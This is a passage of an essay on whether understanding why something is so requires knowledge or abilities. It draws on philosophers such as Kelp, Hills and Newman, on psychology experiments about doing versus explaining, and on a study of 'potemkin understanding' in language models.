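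Kelp finds this plausible but thinks it fits badly with another of Khalifa's claims, that knowing a correct and good explanation is the ideal by which we measure understanding. The reciter already has such an explanation, so he should be at the top of the scale. Khalifa could raise the ideal to the best and most complete explanation, but Kelp argues this would still be wrong. Suppose a student learns the best explanation of why heavy and light bodies fall alike. Later, someone equally trustworthy tells her that heavier bodies fall faster, as Aristotle thought, and she can't decide between them. Then she hears Galileo's argument about two stones tied together and can dismiss Aristotle's account. She understands falling bodies better than she did at the start, although the explanation she knows is the same.

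### Hills's cognitive control

In *Understanding Why* (2016), Alison Hills gives a different account of what the reciter lacks. She holds that to understand why something is so, a person must not only correctly believe that it is so for a certain reason, but also grasp how that reason relates to what it explains and have this relation under their control. Hills divides this cognitive control into six abilities, which people can have to different degrees.

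We can see how they work by asking why a steel ship floats. Water pushes up on an object with a force equal to the weight of the water the object pushes aside. A one-tonne block of steel has a volume of about 0.13 cubic metres, so even fully under water it pushes aside only about 0.13 tonnes of water, and it sinks. If a shipyard makes the same tonne of steel into an open box two metres long, one metre wide and one metre deep, the box sinks only half a metre, because by then it has pushed aside a cubic metre of water, which weighs a tonne.

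| Ability | What someone who understands why the ship floats can do |
|---|---|
| Follow another person's explanation | See, when a friend explains all this, why the shape of the steel matters |
| Explain it in her own words | Say that a hull is mostly air, so the ship is light for its size |
| Infer the fact from the reason | Conclude that a hull will float, given that it can push aside its own weight of water before water comes over the side |
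| Infer a similar fact from a similar reason | Conclude that a hollow concrete barge will float, given its weight and size |
| Give the reason, given the fact | Mention the water that the ship pushes aside, and not its engines |
| Give a similar reason, given a similar fact | Say that a ship with a hole in it sank because water replaced the air and made it too heavy for its size |

The child and the reciter can do little of this beyond saying the words. Most of the abilities involve giving or following explanations, but two involve drawing a conclusion, so Hills's account already includes both explaining and applying. However, the applying happens entirely in thought, so someone could have all six abilities and still not know how to load a boat without tipping it over.

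Hills's list doesn't require the six abilities to have one basis. Her talk of grasping a relation suggests that they all come from the same grasp, but we can imagine someone who acquired them separately. This person learnt to explain floating from a book and to predict it by working in a harbour, where she got used to comparing the weight of a hull with its size. She has never connected the two, so her explanations and predictions match only by accident, as with the pupil who adds by rounding and recites a speech about carrying. To avoid counting her as understanding why things float, Hills would have to add a condition on how the abilities are related.

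### Connections between the parts of an explanation

Newman also thinks understanding requires an ability. He imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that a wing's shape makes the air move faster above it than below, so the pressure underneath is greater, and this keeps the plane up. She knows what the words mean, believes every sentence and can repeat them all. But if he asks her how a hang-glider stays up, she just stares at him. Newman calls what she has semantic ability.

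Newman's philosophy students have what he calls comprehension ability. They see how a difference in pressure produces lift, and they can recognise the same principle in a hang-glider. Some also have problem-solving ability, because they know enough physics to work out what would happen if the wings were twice as large. Newman thinks that understanding an explanation requires comprehension but not problem-solving. He considers Grimm's account too demanding, because it requires people to anticipate how a change in one thing would change another. In the case of the ship, Newman would be satisfied with someone who saw that a canoe floats for the same reason, while Grimm would also require her to anticipate what would happen if the crew doubled the cargo.

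Newman explains comprehension by modelling the mind as a set of "if–then" rules. One rule might be that if air moves faster over the top of a wing, the pressure there is lower. Another might be that if the pressure is lower above the wing than below it, the wing is pushed upwards. Two rules are coupled when one activates the other. On Newman's account, someone knows an explanation when her active rules correctly represent what it says, and she understands it when the correct inferences couple those rules. She learns to make these inferences by generalising from examples and allowing for exceptions, such as that birds fly but penguins don't. Successful predictions strengthen a rule and failed ones weaken it.

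Coupling must be more than one sentence bringing the next to mind, because that also happens when someone recites a poem. The hang-glider is important because a child who had only memorised the order of the sentences would have nothing to say about it, while someone who had inferred lift from pressure could make that inference again.

Kelp's account of understanding centres on the connections between a person's beliefs. Suppose a woman knows four things: a drop of a substance turned a piece of blue litmus paper red, acids and only acids turn blue litmus red, the substance was an acid, and it turned the paper red because it was an acid. She seems to understand what happened quite well. But suppose she heard these four things from four people in four different languages, all of which she speaks, and has never put them together. Kelp thinks she would understand little or nothing, and would not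 understand much more even if she learnt every other fact about the event in this way.

Anna holds each belief because someone told her, and none of them because of the others. Philosophers call the relation between a belief and the reason someone holds it the basing relation. If Anna believed that the substance was an acid *because* the paper turned red and only acids do that, she would be basing that belief on two others. According to Kelp, someone understands a phenomenon as well as possible if she knows everything about it and bases her beliefs on one another in a way that reflects her knowledge of how the facts support and explain one another. The closer people come to this ideal, the better they understand the phenomenon. On this account, understanding is still knowledge, but the knowledge has to be connected.

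### Achilles and the Tortoise

Telling Anna one more thing, namely how her four facts fit together, might not help her. Lewis Carroll's dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895) shows why. Ryle took from it his case of the pupil who accepts the premises but can't see that the conclusion follows. In the dialogue, Achilles writes down two premises and a conclusion.

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
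- (B) The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- (Z) The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not accept Z, and he challenges Achilles to make him accept it. Achilles asks him to accept another statement:

- (C) If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise readily accepts C and asks Achilles to write it down with the others, but he still doesn't accept Z. Achilles then gets him to accept D, the statement that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, but the Tortoise again doesn't accept Z. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand of these statements and has many more to go.

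Achilles' mistake was to add C to the list of premises. C describes the inference that the Tortoise refuses to make, but adding it only gives the Tortoise another premise, and the Tortoise still has to infer Z. People who reason well conclude Z directly from A and B.

The student who memorised the proof is in a similar position. His teacher could tell him that adding an even number of odd numbers gives an even sum, and adding an odd number of them gives an odd sum. He could memorise this too and still not know what to say when she asked him about 7 + 9 + 11, because he would have to see that the rule applied and use it. A second rule about when to use the first would help him no more than extra maxims help Ryle's weak chess player.

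But Carroll's argument is about rules that someone states and accepts, and a person can know a rule without stating it. According to *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016), most philosophers seem to think that Carl Ginet answered Ryle's similar regress in 1975. Ginet argued that people can use what they know without thinking about it. Someone who knows that turning the knob will open the door just turns the knob. An explanationist could similarly say that anyone who really knew C would conclude Z from A and B, and that the Tortoise has only agreed to have C written down.

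I think this is a good reply, but it implies that knowing C includes being ready to draw the inference. If the explanationist says the same about every explanation, then the reciter doesn't know the proof he recites, and the explanationist and Hills agree on what he can't do. They differ only on whether to call it a lack of knowledge.

Newman considers a related objection, that his daughter can't really know what "pressure" means if she can't infer anything from it. He answers that a logic student can know what "I don't own both a cat and a lizard" means but may need help to see that it implies "If I own a cat, I don't own a lizard." It would be strange to say she hadn't understood the first sentence until she saw this. Even if knowing what a sentence means involves being able to draw some inferences from it, it need not involve every inference an explanation requires.

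### Does the reciter simply know too little?

Philosophers who reduce understanding to knowledge can also say that the reciter lacks knowledge of further facts rather than a separate ability. Palmira discusses a later version of Sliwa's view, on which someone understands why a thing is so if and only if she has a *sufficient amount* of knowledge of why it is so. How much knowledge she has depends on which possibilities she recognises and can rule out, and how much is enough depends on the context.

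Sliwa applies this to an example of Hills's. Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern animal farming is cruel. Eleanor believes her. Intuitively, Mary understands why eating meat is wrong and Eleanor does not, although both know the reason. Sliwa argues that Mary knows more, because she can distinguish the ways farming might be cruel and knows which of them occur. In another of Sliwa's examples, a doctor and someone with no medical training hear that a friend died of small cell carcinoma, a type of lung cancer. The doctor understands the death better because her medical knowledge lets her rule out more possibilities. Pritchard's child likewise doesn't know that a damaged wire can get hot enough to set fire to the wood around it.

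Palmira objects that this view leads to an infinite regress. To rule out the possibilities that matter in a context, a person would need to know enough about the context to tell which ones matter. How much knowledge is enough would depend on a second context, which the person would also need to know about, and so on. But the view doesn't seem to require the knowledge that starts this regress. A pupil can know enough to pass an exam without knowing the pass mark. Palmira thinks that a person who didn't know about the context could consider the right possibilities only by luck, but a doctor's training may lead her to consider them even if she has no beliefs about the context.

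One way to make "further facts" precise is to require an explanation of the explanation. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, builds on a logic in which someone knows why a fact φ holds if she knows that some *t*₁ explains it, written K(*t*₁ : φ). To understand why, she must also know that some *t*₂ explains why *t*₁ explains φ, written K(*t*₂ : (*t*₁ : φ)). If φ is the fact that the house burned down, *t*₁ might be the faulty wiring and *t*₂ the way a damaged wire heats up. Wei's new logic allows any number of increasingly demanding levels of understanding and defines ideal understanding as meeting the standard at every level. It does not specify what makes one standard more demanding than another.

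This fits the child, because she could give *t*₁ but not *t*₂. But her parent could also tell her about *t*₂, and she might learn to repeat it as she repeats *t*₁. Adding a third and a fourth level would only give her more to repeat. If having a higher-level explanation means being able to use it, the child may still lack one, but that again makes an ability part of the knowledge.

The reply that the reciter knows too little therefore works for only some cases. The child, Eleanor and the friend with no medical training all lack relevant facts, and they would probably understand better if they learnt them in the ordinary way. Most people who learn how hot wires cause fires start to worry about frayed cords. The reply does not work for Anna, who has all the facts about the litmus paper but has not connected them, or for a logic student who knows every line of a derivation but doesn't see how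 one follows from another. People like Anna may be rare, but some physics students can state a law and not use it, and some language models define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

### Explaining every case and performing none

Reciters fail when asked about a new case. Suppose instead that a system can explain why any ship we describe floats or sinks, even one with an entirely new design, but never loads, builds or steers a ship.

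Khalifa and Sliwa would say that this system understands why ships float, provided that it knows the explanations it gives. Newman would probably agree, since it recognises the same principle in new examples. Hills would ask whether it can also predict which ships will float. Explaining a sinking afterwards is easier, because one already knows that something was wrong and only has to find it. A system that could explain a sinking but not predict one from a ship's weight and shape would lack two of the abilities Hills describes. If it could do both, she would have no reason to require it to load a ship as well.

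Smith (2014) argues in *Explanation, understanding, and control* that understanding why something is the case requires more than representing a successful explanation. It also requires the capacity to use that explanation to form rational intentions in a range of conditions. A system with no crane might still meet this requirement if it would put the heavy containers at the bottom if given a crane, but a system that could not form any intentions would not meet it, however good its explanations were.

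Kelp describes a being that can do even less. It knows everything but cannot act, make predictions or draw inferences. He thinks it understands everything, as long as its knowledge is connected in the right way. This is hard to accept if connected knowledge means believing some things because of others, since it is unclear how a being that cannot draw inferences could do that. Kelp could reply that the being might hold its beliefs for the right reasons without ever having inferred one from another.

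Kelp has a more practical test for ordinary claims that someone understands a subject. Such a claim is true if the person knows enough that she would succeed at the tasks that matter in the context if she also had the necessary skills and conditions were good. By this test, a dyslexic student can understand history despite doing badly in a written exam, and our system can understand if all it lacks is a crane. But if we suppose that the system also has the skill of using an explanation to decide what to do, we may be assuming the ability whose absence made us doubt that it understood.

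If we gave the system a crane and it stacked the heavy containers on top, while correctly explaining that this makes a ship more likely to capsize, we could no longer blame its failure on a lack of equipment. Someone who thinks a correct explanation is enough would still have to say that the system understands why ships capsize. On Smith's account, it would understand only if it could use the explanation in forming its intentions, and the way it loaded the ship would be evidence that it could not.

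## How do doing and explaining come apart in people?

People's explanations and actions can fail to match, like those of the imaginary system that explains why ships capsize and then stacks the heavy containers on top. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, give the example of English tenses. Native speakers choose between "I read" and "I am reading" by intuition, while learners may need someone to explain the difference. Learners may still make mistakes in conversation after they can state the rule, and even native speakers who never make such mistakes may be unable to state it. Buschmeier and colleagues suggest, however, that knowing how to do something and knowing facts about it generally depend on each other. Psychologists have tested how far this is true by looking for people who can do something but not explain it, people who can explain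 it but not do it, and people who do both but whose explanation played no part in what they did.

### Running a factory without being able to say how

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, asked people to control simple systems on a computer. In the best known of these, the player manages a sugar factory. On each turn she chooses how many workers to employ, sees how much sugar they make, and tries to reach a target output and stay there. Nobody tells her what rule the program follows. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, give the rule as

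*P*ₜ = 2*W*ₜ − *P*ₜ₋₁

where *P*ₜ is this turn's sugar in thousands of tons, *W*ₜ is the number of workers in hundreds, and *P*ₜ₋₁ is the sugar made on the turn before. Output and workforce both run from 1 to 12, and on about two-thirds of turns the program also moves the output up or down by one.

Suppose the target is 9,000 tons and the factory last made 6,000. With 800 workers, it now makes 10,000 tons (16 − 6 = 10), which counts as a hit because it is within 1,000 tons of the target. If the manager sensibly keeps the same 800 workers, output drops to 6,000 tons (16 − 10 = 6). Apart from the random changes, output will alternate between these two figures as long as she keeps 800 workers.

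Berry and Broadbent found that practice made people better at controlling the systems but no better at answering written questions about them. Teaching people how the systems worked improved their answers but not their control. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that when the experimenters asked people to write down how they had reached the target, many left the page blank and protested that they couldn't put it into words. Others wrote only that they had increased and decreased the workforce to change the sugar level.

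The managers had clearly learnt something, but they were still far from reliable. In a later experiment with 40 students, reported in *Whether Skill Acquisition is Rule or Instance Based* (Taatgen and Wallach, 2002), practised managers hit the target on about 10 turns out of 40. Choosing the workforce at random would have hit it on about 5.

They seem to have learnt a list of situations. Dienes and Berry describe an experiment by Marescaux, Luc and Karnas, who asked people questions such as how many workers to hire next if they had just employed 400 and made 8,000 tons. People did better when the situation came from their own session and the target was the one they had practised with. Dienes and Fahey found that people were no better than chance in situations they had not met. Chen and colleagues' program LOOK-UP would behave the same way, since it can predict a fall only for times in its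 table.

A sugar factory manager who remembers only that 900 workers produced the right output last time doesn't understand how output depends on the workforce, so it is not surprising that she can't describe it. She is therefore a poor example of someone who understands but cannot explain. Ryle's cook would be a better example, provided that she could cope with unusually large egg yolks.

The experiments also seemed to show that learning to do a task might get in the way of learning to explain it. Berry and Broadbent had compared control scores with question scores in ten conditions, and in nine of them the better managers tended to give fewer correct answers. Only one of these correlations was statistically significant on its own, but the average of all ten was also significant. Buchner and colleagues suggested a simpler reason. Good managers keep the output close to the target, so they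 see few of the 144 possible combinations of previous output and workforce. Bad managers' output varies more, so they see more combinations and have more experience to draw on when asked about one at random.

Buchner and colleagues' first experiment, with 38 students, partly supported this. In the second half of the session, students who met more combinations tended to hit the target less often (a correlation of −0.40) and later answer more questions correctly (0.37). A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together perfectly, −1 that they move in perfect opposition, and 0 that they are unrelated. In a second experiment, some students were given a new target in each block of turns. They met more combinations than the others (39.5 on average against 31.1) but answered fewer of the 24 questions correctly (8.2 against 9.7), so breadth of experience can't be the whole explanation.

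### Is the knowledge unconscious?

Psychologists also disagree about whether such people know things unconsciously or just find them hard to put into words. Asking someone to write down everything she knows is a weak test, because she may leave out whatever she is unsure of. Shanks and St. John proposed in 1994 calling knowledge unconscious only if people also fail more sensitive tests of the specific knowledge they used. The sugar managers pass such tests, because they can say what to do in situations they remember.

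Dienes and Berry accept this result but propose another criterion, on which knowledge is unconscious if people don't know they have it. Their best evidence comes from experiments with invented grammars. People memorise strings of letters such as VTTVTRM. The experimenter then tells them that the strings follow rules and asks which new strings follow them too. In one experiment quoted in *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of this research, people who said they were literally guessing were right 65% of the time, against 50% expected by chance. Dienes and Berry also report that patients with amnesia classified new strings almost as well as other people (63% correct against 67%), but were worse at recognising the strings they had seen (62% against 72%). When Dienes and Berry wrote, nobody had directly applied their criterion to the sugar factory.

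Newell and Shanks, in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, are more sceptical. They point out that people may classify a new string by its resemblance to strings they remember, in which case it would be unfair to expect them to report a rule they never used. They conclude that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they reviewed. McLaren, Dunn and colleagues (2014) agree that nobody has shown that an intelligent unconscious exists, but warn against concluding that there are no unconscious influences at all. Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014), in *Better tests of consciousness are needed*, also think that Newell and Shanks are too sceptical.

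Whichever side is right, a manager who says "it was at 9,000, so I hired 900 again" may be giving an entirely faithful self-explanation. She still hasn't given a domain explanation, because she hasn't said why 900 workers keep the output at 9,000.

### Knowing the law and missing the easy question

Physics teachers often see the opposite problem, in which students can state a law but don't apply it correctly. In 1992, David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory, a multiple-choice test of about thirty questions that require no calculation. The wrong answers are based on beliefs that students commonly hold. One question asks about the forces when a heavy truck collides with a small car. By Newton's third law, each exerts the same force on the other, but many students who can state this law answer that the truck exerts more.

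Eric Mazur, who teaches physics at Harvard, gave his students a test of this type and expected them to find it easy. One student asked whether she should answer according to what he had taught them or how she thought about these things. He then set an examination with two problems about electric circuits. In one, students had to calculate a current and a voltage from given values for the batteries and resistors. In the other, they had to say, among other things, which of the identical light bulbs in a circuit would get brighter or dimmer when a switch closed. The light bulb problem needed only the same basic physics and almost no calculation, but students averaged 4.9 out of 10 on it and 6.9 on the numerical one. About two in five did much worse on the light bulbs, and some got full marks for the calculation and none for the bulbs.

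It is less clear that these students could *explain* circuits. They could state laws accurately and use them successfully in calculations of a familiar form, which is closer to what the reciter in the last section could do with his proof about odd numbers. But Mazur found that they could not apply the laws or the calculations to a simple new case. This shows that a correct statement of a law is weak evidence about what a student will do with it.

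Douglas Huffman and Patricia Heller argued in 1995 that students' answers to different questions on the inventory were only loosely related, so the score might not measure a single concept of force. The test could be at fault, or the students' own ideas about force could be only loosely related. A student may give the right answer about a thrown ball and the wrong one about a truck because she has never considered them together.

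The gap between stating a law and applying it depends a great deal on teaching. Richard Hake (1998) collected results from 62 courses with more than 6,000 students and calculated how much of the possible improvement each class made. A class that rose from 40% to 70%, for example, made half of it. Traditional courses averaged 23% of the possible improvement, and courses in which students regularly discussed problems and got immediate feedback averaged 48%. Teachers volunteered their results, so the figures may overstate the benefit of the newer methods, but a difference this large suggests that better teaching could often prevent the gap.

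Students may also have knowledge they could apply that doesn't come to mind. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, and the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained of "inert ideas", which people receive but never use or test. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied it with a puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also damage the healthy tissue they pass through, so the solution is to aim several weak rays at it from different directions. About one person in ten solves the puzzle unaided. About three in ten solve it after reading a story about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. If the experimenter then suggests that the story might help, about three-quarters do.

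The people who needed the suggestion already had the knowledge to solve the problem and only needed a single remark to connect the two. Dienes and Berry report, however, that a similar hint hindered people who had learnt to control a system like the sugar factory. Without a hint, these people did better on a second, similar task that followed the same rule, but telling them that the two tasks were connected impeded this improvement. Dienes and Berry point out that people in the puzzle experiments could state the information they were told to use, whereas the people controlling the system could not.

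### Thinking that one can explain

People are also poor judges of whether they can explain something. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters. Participants lowered their ratings after writing the fullest explanation they could of how some of the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was much weaker for facts such as the names of capital cities, for procedures such as baking a cake, and for the plots of films.

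Other researchers have found the same drop in people's ratings of their own understanding. Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, found it when schoolchildren tried to explain mechanical devices, but not when they explained procedures. In 2013, Philip Fernbach and colleagues reported that people who tried to explain how a political policy would work lowered their ratings and became more moderate in their views. When Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated these experiments in 2021, people again lowered their ratings, but their political views stayed as extreme as before.

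The people in these experiments could use a zip, so they resemble the sugar managers more than Mazur's students. But they overestimated how much they could explain. One reason may be that a working device is usually in view, and people easily mistake what they can see for what they know. Keil (2010), in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, describes ordinary people's explanations as coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and adds that scientists may not be so different. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) suggests that scientists may also overestimate their understanding. A person's claim to understand how something works is therefore rather weak evidence until she has tried to explain it.

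### Reasons that people invent

The best-known evidence that people misreport why they acted comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977). They laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked shoppers which was the best. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. The shoppers said they had chosen on quality, and those asked about position denied that it had mattered. According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behaviour by inferring a plausible cause, as an observer would, and they are right when that cause happens to be the real one.

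Newell and Shanks think that the shoppers may have been right about their reasons. Suppose that a shopper examines the stockings from left to right and prefers each pair to the one before unless it seems worse. Since all four pairs are identical, she will end up with the one on the far right. She compared only their quality, so she is correct to say that quality was her reason. Position affected only the order in which she looked. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who sees flats on four successive days and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice.

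They also cite later experiments in which people predicted their own behaviour better than observers could, which counts against the claim that we have no better access to our reasons than anyone else does. In 1980, Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can usually report accurately what they are attending to at the time, for example by thinking aloud as they solve a problem. People are less reliable when asked afterwards *why* they did something, because they may never have attended to the cause and must then infer it. For example, a pupil who says "carry the 1" as she writes it is reporting what she is doing, but if she says a week later that she must have carried, she is inferring it.

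Confabulation is hardest to deny in patients whose surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, to treat severe epilepsy. A picture flashed to the left of where such a patient is looking at first reaches only the right hemisphere, and in most people the left hemisphere controls speech. Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a patient, P.S., a snow scene on the left and a chicken's claw on the right, then asked him to point to cards with pictures that went with what he had seen. His right hand pointed to a chicken, and his left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls, pointed to a shovel. Asked why, he said that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

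P.S. explained his own choice falsely, although both his choices were right and shovels are useful for cleaning chicken sheds. He resembles the pupil who adds by rounding and recites a speech about carrying, but she would have recited the same speech whatever method she used, while he made up his explanation to fit what his hand had just done. If his left hand had pointed to an umbrella, he would presumably have found a way to connect umbrellas with chickens. So his explanation depended on his action, even though the reason he gave had played no part in producing it.

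P.S. is unusual even among split-brain patients, because his right hemisphere could understand a good deal of language. There is now also some doubt about how divided these patients are. Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two of them and found that they could report whether and where something had appeared on either side, equally well in words or with either hand. But they could not compare a shape on the left with one on the right. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the patients' perception was divided but their consciousness was not. Gazzaniga and others replied that one hemisphere may cue the other, for example through small eye or body movements, and that some information may travel by routes the surgeons left intact. If P.S. had a vague impression of something cold or white, his speech was less cut off from his left hand than the usual account implies, though his story about the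 chicken shed would still be untrue.

Healthy people can also give reasons for choices they did not make. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the fifteen trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the one they had rejected. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps, and otherwise explained why they had chosen the face now in front of them. One man said that he liked the woman's earrings, but the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. In a later experiment on moral opinions, 69% of people accepted at least one of two statements that the experimenters had secretly reversed, and many argued for the reversed view.

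These results don't show that people are always wrong about their reasons. A person who believes she chose the photograph in her hand may take "why did you choose her?" as a request to say what is attractive about the face. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but before some people saw the swapped photograph, an interviewer helped them describe in detail how they had made their choice. These people noticed 80% of the swaps. They could recall much of how they had chosen, but people don't normally make the effort to do so.

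### Experts and their reasons

Choosing between faces or identical stockings also involves little competence, since there is no right answer. Studies of professional judgement come closer to the case of someone who acts well but explains herself badly. Researchers give an expert many cases, calculate from her decisions how much weight she gave each piece of information, and compare these weights with the ones she reports. Newell and Shanks report a study of 13 stockbrokers in which the two sets of weights correlated at only 0.34. The stockbrokers tended to overestimate how much attention they paid to minor factors.

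Experts report what they relied on more accurately when the question is easier to answer. Harries and colleagues asked doctors whether they would prescribe drugs, such as those that lower cholesterol, for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor twelve bar charts of how much weight different doctors had given each piece of information, including her own chart, and asked her to pick the three most like hers. The doctors included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Lagnado and colleagues asked novices what they had relied on after every prediction, rather than once at the end, and found strong positive correlations between the reported and actual weights.

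The method can also make people look more confused than they are. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who treats excess weight and high blood pressure as interchangeable signs because they usually go together. If researchers invent patients with one but not the other, she may rely on weight for some and blood pressure for others. She will say that both are very important, but the calculation will show only moderate reliance on each. This does not account for everything, however. In two studies by Reilly and Doherty, the calculated weights predicted people's further judgements better than their stated weights did in almost every case. People could recognise the pattern in their decisions but not fully describe it.

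### How closely do they go together?

People's ability to do a task is usually related to their ability to explain it, even when the two differ. Newell and Shanks found that in the studies of judgement they examined closely, people who performed better also tended to know more about which information mattered. Many students scored differently on Mazur's two problems, but about half got similar scores on both. Dienes and Berry describe a version of the control task in which the output depends on the person's latest input plus a constant, which makes the rule much easier to notice. People who learnt this version could answer questions about it and cope with new situations.

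Explaining can also improve what people do. In Berry and Broadbent's experiments, people controlled the systems better when they were given instruction and also talked aloud, but neither helped alone. Michelene Chi and colleagues (1994) asked some schoolchildren to explain each sentence of a text about blood circulation as they read it, while others read the text twice. The children who explained the text learnt more, and their advantage went beyond repeating what it said. People seem more likely to use an explanation when they put it into words while they work or study.

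The order in which the two abilities develop varies, though. Dienes and Berry report an experiment in which Stanley and colleagues had sugar managers stop after every ten turns to write instructions for someone else. The instructions did not help other people until about forty turns after the managers' own performance had suddenly improved. During those forty turns, the managers could not yet explain their improvement. Physics students more often learn the words before they can apply them.

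This evidence makes it hard to hold that understanding requires fully integrated competence. If doctors understood high blood pressure only when they could say exactly how they weighed each symptom, few would qualify. If students understood Newton's laws only when they applied them correctly to every simple case, we would have to say that many who pass the course don't understand them at all, rather than that they understand them partly. Most people would also understand very few of the machines they use. This last result is not absurd, since Rozenblit and Keil's participants came to a similar conclusion themselves, and people may understand less than we usually assume.

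But the requirement that explanations be connected to actions is harder for people to meet when they explain their own behaviour than when they explain the subject they are dealing with. Much of the evidence that people's explanations are unconnected with their actions comes from asking them why they did something. A doctor can misjudge how she weighed the symptoms and still know what high blood pressure does to the arteries. If that knowledge made no difference to what she prescribed, we would have a much stronger reason to doubt that she understood her patients' condition.

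## How do doing and explaining come apart in language models?

Language models show the same two mismatches as people. A model may explain a concept correctly and then misuse it, as Mazur's students did with circuits, or it may do something well but explain it badly, as native speakers do with English tenses. Models are easier to test than people because researchers can ask one model thousands of questions, each in a new conversation that doesn't include its earlier answers.

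### Defining a concept and then misusing it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. Its explanation was clear and correct. When they asked it to write in the scheme, it used words that did not rhyme. When shown what it had written, it answered that the words did not rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no human would give this combination of answers. They say the model has "potemkin understanding", after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

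Mancoridis and colleagues start their argument with exams, which include only a few of the possible questions about a concept. We still take a high mark as evidence that a student understands the concept. They argue that this works because people misunderstand concepts in only a few, predictable ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

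Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of it. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function that gives each text in *X* the value 1 (valid) or 0 (invalid). One interpretation, *c*, is correct. Let *H* be the set of interpretations that humans can have. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of texts such that any interpretation in *H* that agrees with *c* on all of them is *c*. A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with *c* on every text in a keystone set but differs from *c* on some other text. Each text on which it differs is a potemkin.

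Suppose, for example, that people misunderstand haiku in only two ways: some think the pattern is 5, 8, 5, and others think any three-line poem counts. A single poem with 5, 8 and 5 syllables is then a keystone set, because both groups would call it a haiku, so anyone who rejects it understands the concept. Now imagine a system that accepts every poem in the correct pattern except those that mention frogs. It passes by rejecting the test poem, but it is wrong about every haiku that mentions frogs. The test works for people but fails here because no person has this misunderstanding. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid tests of models only if models misunderstand things in the ways people do.

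Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that could correctly define a concept could also use it. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, such as the zero-sum game; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the 224 definitions were correct.

The models then did three kinds of task. In classification, they judged whether something was an example of the concept. The examples included entries from poetry competitions held after the models' training had ended, contributions from doctoral students in economics, and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. In generation, the models wrote their own examples under extra conditions, such as being about friendship, containing dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, they changed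 an example so that it did or did not fit the concept, for instance by filling a gap in a haiku. For concepts that a model had defined correctly, the average failure rate was 0.55 in classification and 0.40 in both generation and editing.

### How bad are these results?

The first of these figures, 0.55, means that about 27.5% of the classification answers were wrong. A model that guessed would get half of the questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the share of wrong answers to make a rate of 1 correspond to guessing. They did not double the other two rates, so the models failed about 40% of the time when they wrote or edited examples. On classification, DeepSeek-R1 did best, with about 24% of its answers wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 33%.

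The results also varied widely by subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote or edited examples of psychological biases, but it failed 42% of the time when it wrote examples of literary techniques. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to write a game theory example, but it had only one attempt at each of the nine concepts, and some of the tasks were fiddly. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes (outcomes in which nobody could do better without someone else doing worse), and could also forbid repeated numbers. A person who understood Pareto optimality might still make a mistake on this task.

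Mancoridis and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, so it is unknown how often people would fail them. They answered the worry that the tasks were too hard with examples of mistakes that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples show that some of the models' errors are strange, but not how many. For the Reddit posts, the "correct" answer was the majority view of three psychologists, so whenever one disagreed with the other two, this method would have marked the dissenting psychologist wrong.

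Whether a correct definition is a keystone even for people is also doubtful. Students learn definitions by heart, and Mazur's students could state laws that they failed to apply. The formal definition of a keystone set also leaves no room for slips. Someone who knows exactly what a haiku is may still miscount the syllables in a line. If her slip counts as part of her interpretation, no short list of questions can be a keystone set for people, since anyone might answer them all correctly and miscount on the next poem. If slips don't count, we need a way to tell which of a model's errors are slips. People who can define slant rhyme would probably still be wrong about fewer than a quarter of examples, but without a human comparison we can only guess how many fewer.

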